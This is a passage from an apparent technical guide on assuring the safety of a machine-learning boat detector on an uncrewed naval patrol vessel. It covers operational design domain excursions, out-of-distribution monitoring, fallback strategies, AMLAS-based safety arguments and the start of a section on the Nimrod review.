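Many excursions are accidental, such as when fog rolls in or salt builds up on the lens. Sometimes the boundary is unclear, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow and then encounters sleet. The team can use weather records and patrol logs to estimate how often accidental excursions will occur.

That approach fails when an adversary causes the vessel to operate outside its design domain. A smuggler might lure the vessel out of the harbour or wait for fog before moving. For these cases the team needs a conditional claim, such as "if visibility falls below two kilometres for any reason, the vessel slows to 3 metres a second".

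A commander might also order the vessel to stay out after sunset, knowing that the navy has approved its detector only for daylight. A sensor that detects dusk adds little here, because the commander already knows. The open questions are what evidence supports the decision and who has the authority to make it.

### Requirements before and during service

JSP 936 covers excursions in several places. Under paragraph 160, verification data should include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. For the one-metre wave limit, testers might film boats in waves of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 metres. This would show whether, beyond the limit, the detector gets slightly worse or almost entirely stops working, which affects how quickly the vessel has to react.

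Paragraph 171 requires developers to demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the ODD. The AI can behave safely even when it detects poorly. For example, a detector that finds hardly any boats in fog could still be safe if it signals that it cannot detect reliably and the vessel slows down in response.

Developers cannot test everything outside the ODD, and paragraph 171 does not specify how much they must test. Paragraph 209 is more practical because it requires assurance where excursions can reasonably be expected. In the harbour, these would include sunset, fog and very small boats, but probably not pack ice. They may also include excursions caused by an adversary.

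Once the vessel is in service, paragraph 179 requires monitoring the environment at a rate that suits the context. If fog reduces visibility by 100 metres a minute, visibility takes 15 minutes to fall from the ODD's limit of two kilometres to the 500 metres at which the detector must report boats, so one check a minute is plenty. Glare can appear much faster, because it depends on how fast the vessel turns. At 3 degrees a second, the vessel can turn 60 degrees towards the sun in 20 seconds, so it should check for glare at least every second or two.

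The Ministry of Defence separately requires monitoring of the AI's performance. This matters because the detector can get worse while every condition in the ODD still holds, for example if the lens gets scratched.

### The SACE method

SACE is a method for building a safety case for an autonomous system, and one of its eight stages deals with operation outside the intended context. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "operational domain model" for what is, in effect, the system's ODD. For the example vessel, the work would go as follows:

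1. **Describe the conditions outside.** The team lists how they differ from those inside and uses a method such as HAZOP or STPA to find hazards. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a team can analyse only the conditions it can imagine.
2. **Make sure the vessel recognises the boundary.** It may have to measure a substitute. In one of their examples, a car has a limit on rainfall but no direct measurement of it, so it uses the point at which its automatic wipers switch to their fast setting.
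3. **Check the transitions.** The vessel can be inside or outside the ODD, with its autonomy on or off, which gives four states. It should never switch its autonomy on while it is outside.
4. **Choose a minimum risk strategy.** This might be to return to the ODD, slow down, stop or hand control to the operator.
5. **Show that the vessel carries out the strategy,** using trials, simulation or analysis.

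The second step usually needs a margin, because sensors are noisy and take time to respond. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a drone able to fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit. If the vessel similarly treats 0.9 metres as its wave limit, it has some time to react before the waves reach one metre.

A single limit can also make a system switch back and forth. If the waves vary between 0.8 and 1.0 metres, the vessel might abandon and resume its patrol ten times an hour, handing control to the operator each time. It could instead leave autonomous patrol at 0.9 metres and resume only after the waves have stayed below 0.7 for ten minutes. This reduces patrol time somewhat but gives the operator far fewer handovers.

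The stage works best for short, accidental excursions. Hawkins and colleagues expect time outside the domain to be limited or even momentary, but a commander may want to keep the vessel outside it all night. Most of the text for this stage dates from 2022, since the 2026 revision mainly changed the guidance on verification.

### Direct checks

A direct check compares a measurement, such as the light level, with the ODD's limit for it. The check is conventional software, so engineers can trace it to a requirement and test it at the limit. It covers only conditions that someone anticipated and that a sensor can measure.

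Even a simple check that a system is within its operational design domain (ODD) depends on a chain of steps. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snow. The truck has to measure the snowfall correctly, recognise that it has left the ODD, and carry out a manoeuvre that reduces the risk. Their starting framework left out the manoeuvre, so they had to add it. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 91 per cent of the time.

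Loba and colleagues suggest using the rate of missed snowfall as an indicator in service. The navy could track missed fog in the same way by comparing the vessel's visibility readings with those from a weather station on the harbour wall. The vessel's own log would not record fog that its sensor had missed, just as it would not record missed boats.

### Statistical detection of unfamiliar images

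The vessel has no sensor that can check whether another boat is shorter than three metres before the detector finds it. In such cases, developers can use out-of-distribution detection, which estimates how much an input differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of methods.

Some methods use the network's own confidence. Suppose the network gives each part of the image a raw score for "boat" and another for "wave", then converts the scores into a probability:

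p(boat) = e^(boat score) / (e^(boat score) + e^(wave score))

A low probability for the network's best answer suggests that the image is unfamiliar. However, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 8 and 5 give the same probability, 95 per cent, as scores of 2 and −1. The best answer can therefore have a high probability even when the image provides little evidence for any answer.

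"Energy" methods use the formula's denominator instead. Its natural logarithm is 8.05 for the higher pair of scores and 2.05 for the lower pair, so a threshold of 5 would flag the lower pair as unfamiliar.

Other methods measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images. Developers can also use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Another option is to run several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

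Some of these methods are part of the boat detector, while others add a separate model. A separate model can be more independent, but if it is also a neural network, developers have to assure a second learned component. Christensen and colleagues leave neural methods out of their comparison for this reason, noting that each would need its own ODD.

### How well the detectors work

Any statistical detector trades missed excursions against false alarms, so Hodge and colleagues recommend a requirement that states both rates, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Developers cannot test a requirement that specifies only "a robust detector".

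Published results are a weak guide to how well these detectors would work for the navy. Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying them in safety-critical fields, and note that performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. In one comparison they cite, no scoring method was best across all data sets and models. In another, 20 detection methods generally did worse when the training labels contained errors.

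They also cite a system that recognised unfamiliar images closely resembling familiar ones with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but somebody has to know those names beforehand. The single accuracy figure also combines missed excursions with false alarms, so it gives little indication of how many home-made rafts a similar system would flag in this harbour.

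False alarms add up when the system checks every image. If it checks one image a second and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour patrol. Waiting for several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would reduce that number but delay the response, as with the radar's echoes.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

Hodge and colleagues warn that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". The table shows why the two need separate evidence.

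| | The detector finds the boat | The detector misses the boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | A ferry in clear weather | A low skiff against a bright sun |
| **Unfamiliar image** | A yacht in fancy dress for a regatta | A home-made raft |

The training data may contain hundreds of low skiffs against the sun, so an out-of-distribution detector may not flag another one, even though the boat detector missed 60 of the 100 such skiffs in the test set described earlier. The out-of-distribution detector might also flag the regatta yacht, which the boat detector finds easily.

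An image can also be unfamiliar to a detector while being inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that appears in the data often enough. For the boat detector, a two-metre dinghy is outside the ODD, a four-metre raft may be inside it but missing from the data, and the low skiff is in the data but poorly learned. All three could lead to a collision, although only the dinghy is an excursion from the ODD.

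### How much a monitor recovers

After-dark patrols, poor visibility and high waves make up 1.7 of the 2 per cent of encounters in the table that fall outside the ODD. Direct checks could cover these three conditions and, if they never fail, would catch 85 per cent of excursions. An image monitor that flags one in three of the very small boats would bring the total to 90 per cent.

Suppose also that the fallback is perfect, so the vessel never fails to avoid a boat once it has recognised an excursion. The probability of a miss is then

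0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00108

This is a large improvement on 0.00198 but still above the target of 0.001. If the fallback worked only 95 per cent of the time, the result would be about 0.00113.

With a perfect fallback, the vessel would have to catch 98 per cent of excursions to meet the target. Since the direct checks already catch everything they can, the image monitor would have to flag 87 per cent of the very small boats, up from a third. Alternatively, the navy could require better performance inside the ODD. A limit of 0.00092 would be enough, but the trial would then need about 3,260 encounters without a miss, up from 2,995.

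The image monitor can also raise false alarms. About three in 1,000 encounters involve a boat shorter than three metres, and the monitor flags one of the three. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 encounters inside the ODD, it raises 49 false alarms for the one small boat it detects.

Training the detector on very small boats is probably a better investment. If it missed 1 per cent of them instead of 5, the overall figure would fall to 0.001 with the same monitor. Once trials had confirmed this, the navy could extend the ODD to cover these boats and might no longer need the image monitor for them.

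### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The sum assumes a perfect fallback, but even choosing a good one can be difficult. A fail-safe system enters a low-risk state when something goes wrong, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function. Under paragraph 209, projects must consider this choice carefully where adversaries may cause excursions.

If the example vessel stops in fog, which is the obvious fail-safe response, it can drift into the ferry channel, and somebody could board it.

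The vessel could keep moving under restrictions. Osborne and Hawkins call the conditions for this a "reduced operational domain model". A system might enter it after a fault, a change in the environment or both. In fog, the vessel might travel at 3 metres a second, rely on radar, and avoid the ferry channel and the moorings. Slowing down would do little to protect a skiff that the radar never detected, so the team would still need evidence that few wooden skiffs use the route home.

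Stopping can be much more dangerous when people are on board. Suppose a learned system drives an army truck and meets thick smoke outside its ODD. It should stop if it is on a training ground. But on a road where an ambush is likely, stopping for ten minutes might carry a 1 in 500 chance that a soldier is killed, compared with 1 in 5,000 for driving on slowly. An enemy who knew the truck always stopped for smoke could also use smoke to stop it at a place of their choosing.

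No single fallback is right for both places. The crew could choose a fallback before setting out, based on the threat. The fail-operational setting would need more evidence, because the truck has to keep driving safely in conditions its normal system cannot handle.

Handing control to a person is another option, but it takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. The operator of the example vessel has at most that long to notice a drifting skiff and order a stop. Pressing a stop button is easier than steering, but people who rarely take over lose practice, and the handover usually comes when conditions are already difficult. It must also always be clear whether the operator or the vessel is in control.

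### Excursions that a commander authorises

Operating outside the ODD is sometimes the right decision. Suppose intelligence suggests an attack on the ferry terminal tonight, and the harbour commander wants the vessel to patrol for ten hours after dark.

At the usual rate, the vessel would meet one boat on a collision course during the patrol. If the detector misses 5 per cent of boats, 1 per cent of misses end in a collision and half of collisions are fatal, the patrol would cause an expected 0.00025 deaths, 50 times as many as ten hours in daylight. If, as assumed earlier, patrols prevent half of all attacks and an attack kills 20 people, the patrol is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes when the chance of an attack that night is above 1 in 40,000.

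A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, spread evenly, is about 1 in 365,000 a night, which is too low to justify routine night patrols on this calculation. Specific intelligence that raised the chance to 1 in 1,000 for one night would easily justify a patrol that night, even if the detector missed half of all boats in the dark, which would put the break-even chance at 1 in 4,000. The risk would still have to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the vessel should go slowly, carry bright lights and keep away from the moorings if it can do so without spoiling the patrol.

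UK military aviation has operational emergency clearances for use beyond normal cleared limits. JSP 936's paragraphs on excursions set out no equivalent for AI and do not specify who may authorise an excursion. The general rules on risk ownership suggest that the duty holder's acceptance of the risk of daylight patrols, which was based on daylight evidence, does not cover a patrol in the dark. Someone with the authority to accept the higher risk would have to make a new decision. Unless the duty holder has delegated that authority to the harbour commander, the commander should ask before starting a night patrol.

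It would be sensible to settle this before an emergency. The duty holder could agree that the commander may order a night patrol on specific intelligence, for one night at a time and at no more than 3 metres a second. The commander would decide whether the intelligence was specific enough, and the duty holder would still own the risk within those limits. Anything beyond them would need a new decision.

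The fishermen bear most of this risk but have no part in the decision. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who judge it acceptable, and want the basis for that judgement documented and communicated. The navy may be unable to tell fishermen about the intelligence, but it could warn them that an uncrewed vessel will be out after dark.

Authorised excursions also count towards the collision rate. If more frequent night patrols raised the share of encounters outside the ODD from 2 to 10 per cent, the overall probability of a miss without a monitor would be 0.0059, nearly six times the target. Night patrols would then no longer be exceptional, so the navy should test the detector in the dark and either extend the ODD or stop sending the vessel out at night.

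## Building the safety argument for the learned component

The navy now has a hazard log, a radar monitor, limits on missed boats, a plan for trials and rules for leaving the operational design domain (ODD). No single one of these is enough for the duty holder to decide whether to accept the vessel. The safety argument combines them, and for the boat detector it must also compensate for the broken trace between requirements and behaviour. All figures for the vessel are again illustrative.

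### Two notations

A long argument in ordinary prose can hide a missing step, so safety engineers often draw the argument as well. Two notations are common.

In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), a claim asserts something about the system, evidence consists of facts that support a claim, and an argument explains why the support is sufficient. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, prior experience, testing or formal analysis, according to Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. A claim that nobody supports becomes an assumption. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl use five standard steps, which came from an analysis of real safety cases:

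- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of boat.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as a second vessel of the same build.
- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- Calculation or proof derives one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a fact directly to the claim it supports.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a goal and an item of evidence is a solution. A strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Context, assumptions and justifications go in separate boxes. The table shows one small argument in both notations.

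| The argument in words | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports low skiffs in bright sun early enough | Claim | Goal |
| "Early enough" means before the skiff is within 488 metres | Concretion | Context |
| Consider drifting skiffs and moving skiffs separately | Argument (decomposition) | Strategy |
| No skiff exceeds 8 metres a second | Assumption | Assumption |
| The skiffs in the trial are like those in the harbour | Side claim | Justification |
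| Report of the sea trial | Evidence | Solution |

A side claim gives the reason a step is valid, and it needs support like any other claim. A GSN justification is usually only a statement, although engineers can attach a separate confidence argument to it. The difference is smaller in practice, since Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space. If the navy ran its trial with three freshly painted skiffs, the weakness would be in the fifth row, and a diagram without that row would look just as convincing.

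GSN users also share patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but they can be dangerous where their assumptions don't hold. For instance, a ferry company's pattern might rely on radar as a backup, which would be reasonable around steel-hulled vessels but not around wooden ones, which are harder for radar to detect.

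### Scope and requirements in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for assuring machine learning. The method has six stages, each with its own activities, documents and safety argument pattern. A team that finds problems at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. The method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment.

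AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to use it with guidance on the wider system, such as SCSC-153A, a set of objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network.

In the first stage, scoping, the claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. The evidence is those requirements, along with descriptions of the system, the environment and the component's role. The requirements can be looser where another part of the system backs up the component, as the radar monitor does for ferries.

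Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a detector that finds stop signs for an automated car. They start from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and from the number of signs the car will meet. They also allow for the car's speed, its brakes and the number of video frames in which each sign appears. The result is three requirements:

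- The detector finds a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when it is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 20 frames a second, the second requirement would still permit a false sign detection about every five seconds, so the rest of the car has to ignore isolated detections. The requirements therefore make sense only with a description of the system around the detector.

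The pattern assumes that the system safety process has identified the right requirements, and this is the typical weakness at this stage. If the hazard analysis missed a hazard, the car or vessel could still be unsafe even if every later stage succeeded.

The second stage turns these requirements into ones that developers can test on a model. The claim at this stage is that the new requirements preserve the intent of the original ones. The evidence is an expert review, or a simulation in which a component that meets the new requirements goes through a set of scenarios. AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of requirement, one on performance and one on robustness, meaning performance when conditions vary.

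The performance requirement for the stop signs is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The robustness requirement is that the detector maintains this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

A typical weakness is that the measure does not match the danger. Detectors usually earn credit for a box if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. As calculated earlier, a skiff at 500 metres is about 15 pixels long and 2 high. If the detector draws a box of the right size but one pixel too high, then

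overlap = 15 × 1 = 15 pixels, total area = 15 × 3 = 45 pixels, ratio = 0.33

The report counts as wrong, even though the planner would have avoided the skiff. Conversely, a detector can score well by drawing very accurate boxes around yachts and still miss skiffs. Paterson and colleagues accept that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, and they require developers to show that the 0.90 score satisfies all three original requirements. The example only outlines how to show this, which is the hard part.

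The vessel's own requirement, "Report every small boat within 500 metres", also needs rewriting to use the limits on misses calculated earlier. It is written in absolutes, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, points out that a learned component will fail any such requirement.

### Four properties of the data

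In the third stage, the team claims that the data are good enough to develop and verify the model. The evidence includes the data requirements, a report that justifies them, a log of how the team collected and changed the data, and checks of the four properties that the Ministry of Defence also names. In the stop-sign example, the team has German pictures for a car that will drive in Britain. The table shows how the team deals with each property and what doubt remains.

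| Property | What it means in AMLAS | What the team does | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data resemble what the system and its sensors will meet | Removes signs that British roads do not have, and shows that the two cameras are comparable | Removing German signs does not supply missing British ones |
| Accurate | Errors in collection and labelling stay within limits | Trains the labellers and checks a random sample | Labellers and checkers may overlook the same things |
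| Balanced | Each class has enough examples | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed signs | Each wildlife warning is as rare as before |
| Complete | The data cover every relevant condition | Adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain | Synthetic rain may not look like real rain |

Completeness quickly becomes demanding. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but completeness requires samples of every viable one.

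In its nuclear report, Adelard groups the properties differently, as relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. Integrity includes security, so a data set that an attacker could have altered would fail even if its labels looked accurate. Adelard also wants the data to cover failures of other components. For the boat detector, that would include pictures taken through a lens coated with salt.

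Paterson and colleagues divide the data into three sets. Developers train and adjust the model on development data and compare finished candidates on internal test data. The final test uses verification data, which people independent of the developers must collect and manage so that developers cannot tailor the model to that test.

The verification data have to be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete. They should contain plenty of difficult but realistic cases, gathered by people who are trying to make the model fail. For the boat detector, half the pictures might show low skiffs in glare. Such a set is good for finding faults, but it can't give a direct estimate of the miss rate in service, so the vessel also needs the trials described earlier.

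Many developers split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets. Adelard explains that such a test measures how well the model fits the data, but cannot reveal a deficiency shared by both sets. If every picture comes from one summer, the detector could score perfectly on the test and still fail in November.

### Learning, verification and deployment

At the fourth stage, the developers claim that they chose a suitable type of model, settings and training method, and that the resulting model meets its requirements on the internal test data. Much of the evidence is a log of each decision and the reason for it. For the stop signs, the developers start from a network used in an automated truck because they believe the scenes are similar enough. They train many candidates and choose one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false detections.

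The log records what the developers believed, which may be wrong, and it may omit the early stages of training. Many suppliers build on an existing trained model, and Adelard warns that such models often lack records of their code or training data. They could therefore contain undetected backdoors, which make a model misbehave in particular circumstances. If the navy's contractor begins with a general-purpose detector from the internet, its log may be well kept but cover only the last few weeks of training.

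**Verification**, the fifth stage, supports the claim that the model meets each requirement on inputs that were not used to develop it. Besides test results, the argument needs evidence that the test data suit the requirement and that the test computer resembles the one used in operation.

Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement the tests. In the example, developers model fog with a strength ε and apply it to the verification images. The tool DeepCert can check whether any fog weaker than a given ε changes the network's classification of those images. In an illustrative graph, performance falls below the requirement once ε exceeds 0.5. If fog on the road stays below that strength, the developers can argue that the detector is robust to it.

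The proof covers only those images and that mathematical model of fog. Someone still has to show how many metres of visibility an ε of 0.5 corresponds to, and that real fog affects a camera as the model assumes. Paterson and colleagues add that the techniques do not yet scale to many of the large networks used in industry.

In the final stage, deployment, the team argues that the component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the real system. The evidence includes tests of the integrated system, plans for monitoring it, and a log of assumptions about the hardware, software and environment. In the example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights less precisely. A similar change could affect the vessel. If the detector reports only objects with confidence scores above 0.5, and a distant skiff scores 0.51 on the developers' computer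 but 0.49 on board, the detector will not report the skiff to the planner. The team therefore has to repeat the verification tests on the final hardware.

An assumption that nobody noticed will not be in the log. For example, the log might not record the assumption that the camera's view will stay clear, and a technician might later fit an aerial that blocks a few degrees of it.

Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, an emergency braking system for cars and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The braking study was independent of York. These studies are good evidence that people can use the method, but no evidence that it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues still list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify the data properties among the open questions. The second and third stages also looked weakest on these two points.

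### Two approaches commissioned by Dstl

Before AMLAS, Dstl had already paid for two other approaches. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led a group of companies and universities that adapted five principles from software safety. McCloskey and colleagues explain what machine learning does to each:

1. Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Nobody can list every situation at sea, so McCloskey and colleagues suggest partial specifications.
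2. The detailed design must preserve the intent of those requirements. Decisions about data, model and training depend on one another, so developers have to justify each step as they take it.
3. The software must satisfy its safety requirements. Testing may be the only way to check, and it can never cover every input.
4. Developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour in the software. To do this they need to track how their decisions interact and know the limits of their data, algorithms and measures.
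5. Confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk.

For conventional software, integrity levels help with the fifth principle, since a higher level requires more rigorous work. In 2019, McCloskey and colleagues found no such levels for machine learning, so developers had to justify how much confidence was enough for each project. Later proposals, such as Nagy's 14 tasks for US projects, give developers more guidance. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, moves from the structure of the argument to the evidence that supports it.

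The other approach is Adelard's template for a learned sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues start with the claim that the sensor has a required property, such as finding boats early enough. They first separate out conventional issues such as heat, electrical supply and hardware failure, which ordinary engineering tests can cover. The rest of the argument has two branches. In the development branch, the team argues that the algorithm is suitable, the tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate and the training process is good. In the trials branch, it argues from the sensor's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. The team then has to explain, in a side claim, how confidence from the two branches combines.

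The template also ranks evidence by how closely its source resembles the real job. If a general-purpose detector processed 20 images a second on a standard collection of photographs, this would support a claim about its speed, which hardly depends on what the photographs show, but not a claim about how well it finds skiffs. Trials range from full simulation, through real hardware with simulated inputs and then controlled test areas, to ordinary operation, becoming more realistic but less controlled. In the harbour, a staged approach by a hired skipper would come near the middle, since the boat is real but the navy can choose the time and course.

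The Frazer-Nash principles start from hazards, so applying them would expose a missing requirement about skiffs even if the detector met all its written requirements perfectly. Adelard's template takes the required property as given, but it covers how to weigh 300 encounters at sea against 100,000 in a simulator, which the principles leave open. Paterson and colleagues fault the template for not linking the argument to the work that developers do at each stage. AMLAS provides that link but has no equivalent of the template's calculation for combining development and trial evidence.

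Adelard's 2026 nuclear report concludes that the main argument should be about the whole system's ability to tolerate, detect or recover from the learned component's failures. British nuclear regulators expect a case for computer-based systems to have two legs, one showing excellent production and the other consisting of independent checks of the finished system. Adelard finds both legs weak for learned components. There is little settled good practice to comply with, and independent testers can mostly treat the model only as a black box. With conventional software, they can test near the limits of an input and infer what happens in between, but learned models have failed far from any limit that a tester would think to try.

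It also warns against relying on a model's own confidence scores in operation, since little evidence links them to the chance that an answer is right. If the vessel's planner slowed down only for boats detected with a score above 0.8, the safety case would need trials at that threshold.

### The example vessel's argument

The navy can use AMLAS for the detector's part of the argument. That part supports a higher claim about hazards, and separate claims cover the rest of the vessel. The top claim is that the vessel is safe enough to patrol the harbour approaches by day, within its ODD and the limits in its command summary. This top claim depends on all eight claims in the table.

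| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has found the hazards and the detector's part in each | Hazard log, records of the analyses, reviews with fishermen | **The list may be incomplete** |
| 2. The detector's limits are strict enough | Calculation from the tolerable collision rate; joint trials of radar and camera on wooden boats | Radar may do worse in waves that the trials did not include |
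| 3. The data represent the sea area | Harbour survey; pictures with records of sun, waves and hull; second check of labels | **The survey may miss seasons, boats or backgrounds** |
| 4. The developers built the detector in the way they recorded | Development log; an independent rebuild from the same data and code | Part of the model came from elsewhere |
| 5. The detector stays within its limits | Sea trials and a set of difficult pictures, both run by a separate team | **The tests may share faults with the training or with each other** |
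| 6. The installed detector behaves like the tested one | Repeat of the tests on the vessel's own computer and camera | Later changes to the vessel |
| 7. The rest of the vessel contains the remaining misses | Tests of the radar monitor and speed limits | A low wooden skiff may escape both sensors |
| 8. The vessel responds safely when it leaves the ODD | Tests of its checks and fallbacks | Very small boats cross the boundary without triggering a check |

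Putting the claims together can reveal a gap that no single document shows. Suppose the trial team records 3,000 encounters without a miss, 300 of them with low wooden skiffs in bright sun. The result supports the overall limit of one miss in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. For those skiffs, however, it supports a limit of only about one in 100, and the limit calculated earlier is one in 3,000. Claim 5 therefore fails for the boats that matter most, so the top claim also fails.

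This is an assurance deficit, and the detector itself may work well. The navy could collect thousands more skiff encounters or add the thermal camera, which would relax the limit. It could also narrow the top claim to exclude patrols in low, bright sun, which would reduce patrol time but could be done at once.

### The three weakest inferences

Three steps in the argument depend on something that the evidence beneath them cannot establish.

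The safety argument also relies on the inference that the data represent the sea area. The team can divide its pictures by four sun angles, three wave heights, three hull materials, three lengths, three backgrounds and whether the boat is moving, which makes 648 combinations. A collection of 10,000 boats would average 15 in each, but harbour traffic is uneven, so many combinations would be empty. Counting the boats in each combination takes little effort and shows where to collect more pictures. Even if every combination were filled, the count would cover only the features that somebody thought to list. It would not reveal that the detector associated skiffs with orange buoys, because nearness to a buoy was not a listed feature. Pictures from a second harbour would test this inference better than more pictures from the first.

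The safety argument must show that the tests are independent. A separate test team is necessary, but it may use the same labelling company as the developers. Suppose the verification pictures contain 1,000 skiffs and the labellers overlook the 20 faintest. If the detector misses the same 20 and finds the rest, its recorded miss rate is zero but its true miss rate is 2 per cent. The navy could check for this by recording each skiff's position during filming with a satellite receiver on board, instead of relying on people to find the skiff in the pictures afterwards.

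Repeated use also wears out a test. If an unacceptable detector has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the contractor submits 20 such detectors in turn, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

if the results are independent. Adelard warns developers about fitting their models to the test cases as they revise them, so the team should record every attempt and keep some verification data unused.

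Testing against the hazard list cannot show that the list is complete. Paterson and colleagues describe prostate cancer software whose operators found a hazard, after it entered use, that the design team had not identified. The software correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. A test that counted correct diagnoses would have scored those cases as successes.

Having two teams identify hazards independently could give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, they have found 46 between them. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and their formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which suggests that about four hazards remain unidentified. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for both teams to imagine. It is still more informative than a signed statement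 that the list is complete, and it could support the weaker claim recommended earlier, that the team used all reasonable means.

### What a good process can show

Nobody can test the detector in every situation, so much of the evidence concerns how the developers built it, including who checked the labels, which data went into training, and why they chose one candidate over another. But a team can do all this properly and still produce a detector that misses too many boats.

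The usual argument for relying on process evidence in conventional software is that each stage of a good process prevents faults or finds those from the stage before. Adelard doubts that this works for most learned models, because developers cannot trace how a decision about data or training affects behaviour. Two contractors could keep equally good logs while one's detector misses one skiff in 5,000 and the other's misses one in 50. Process records alone are therefore not enough to show that the risk is low.

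Process evidence is more useful for making test results believable. A trial with no missed detections means little if the test pictures were also in the training set, or if the contractor changed the model the following week. Records of the data and model versions can rule out both. Process evidence can also address a specific cause in the hazard log, such as when a second check of the labels finds distant skiffs that the first labeller overlooked.

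It may also reduce the amount of testing, which is how Adelard's template for Dstl uses it. The development branch gives the team some confidence before the trial, and the trial then changes it. Suppose that the detector either just meets the limit of one miss in 1,000 or is a bad one that misses one boat in 200. Let g be the team's initial confidence that it is acceptable. After a trial without a miss,

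new confidence = g × A / (g × A + (1 − g) × B)

where A is the chance that an acceptable detector gets through the trial and B is the chance that a bad one does. For 500 encounters, A is 0.61 and B is 0.08. A team that was 80 per cent confident beforehand becomes 97 per cent confident. That looks like a large saving on the 2,995 encounters calculated earlier, although the two kinds of confidence are not quite the same thing.

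The result depends on figures that the trial did not supply. If the initial confidence was only 50 per cent, the final figure is 88 per cent. If it was 80 per cent but a bad detector would miss one boat in 500, the final figure is 87 per cent, because a bad detector of that kind would often pass the trial. Bloomfield and colleagues point to "conservative" versions of the calculation, which use prior knowledge but reduce the risk from optimistic guesses. The team still has to justify that prior knowledge.

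The best justification would be a record of how earlier detectors built by the same process performed in service. If ten had all met their limits, and the process had not changed, the navy could be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of detectors built that way would meet theirs. Machine-learning methods change so quickly that few contractors are likely to have even ten comparable cases.

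Process evidence is therefore much more useful for rejecting a claim than for establishing one. If the log shows verification pictures in the training set, the duty holder can reject the trial result on that basis alone. A log without such faults lets the duty holder take the 3,000 encounters seriously, but it adds almost no evidence about skiffs in bright sun, which the trial team met only 300 times.

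## Independent challenge and upkeep in service

The duty holder will find out that the trials included too few skiffs only if somebody compares the trial records with the limits. Reviewers of the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft let much more obvious errors through. In 2006 one of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The vessel's figures below are again illustrative.

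### The Nimrod safety case

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in October 2009. He explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach.

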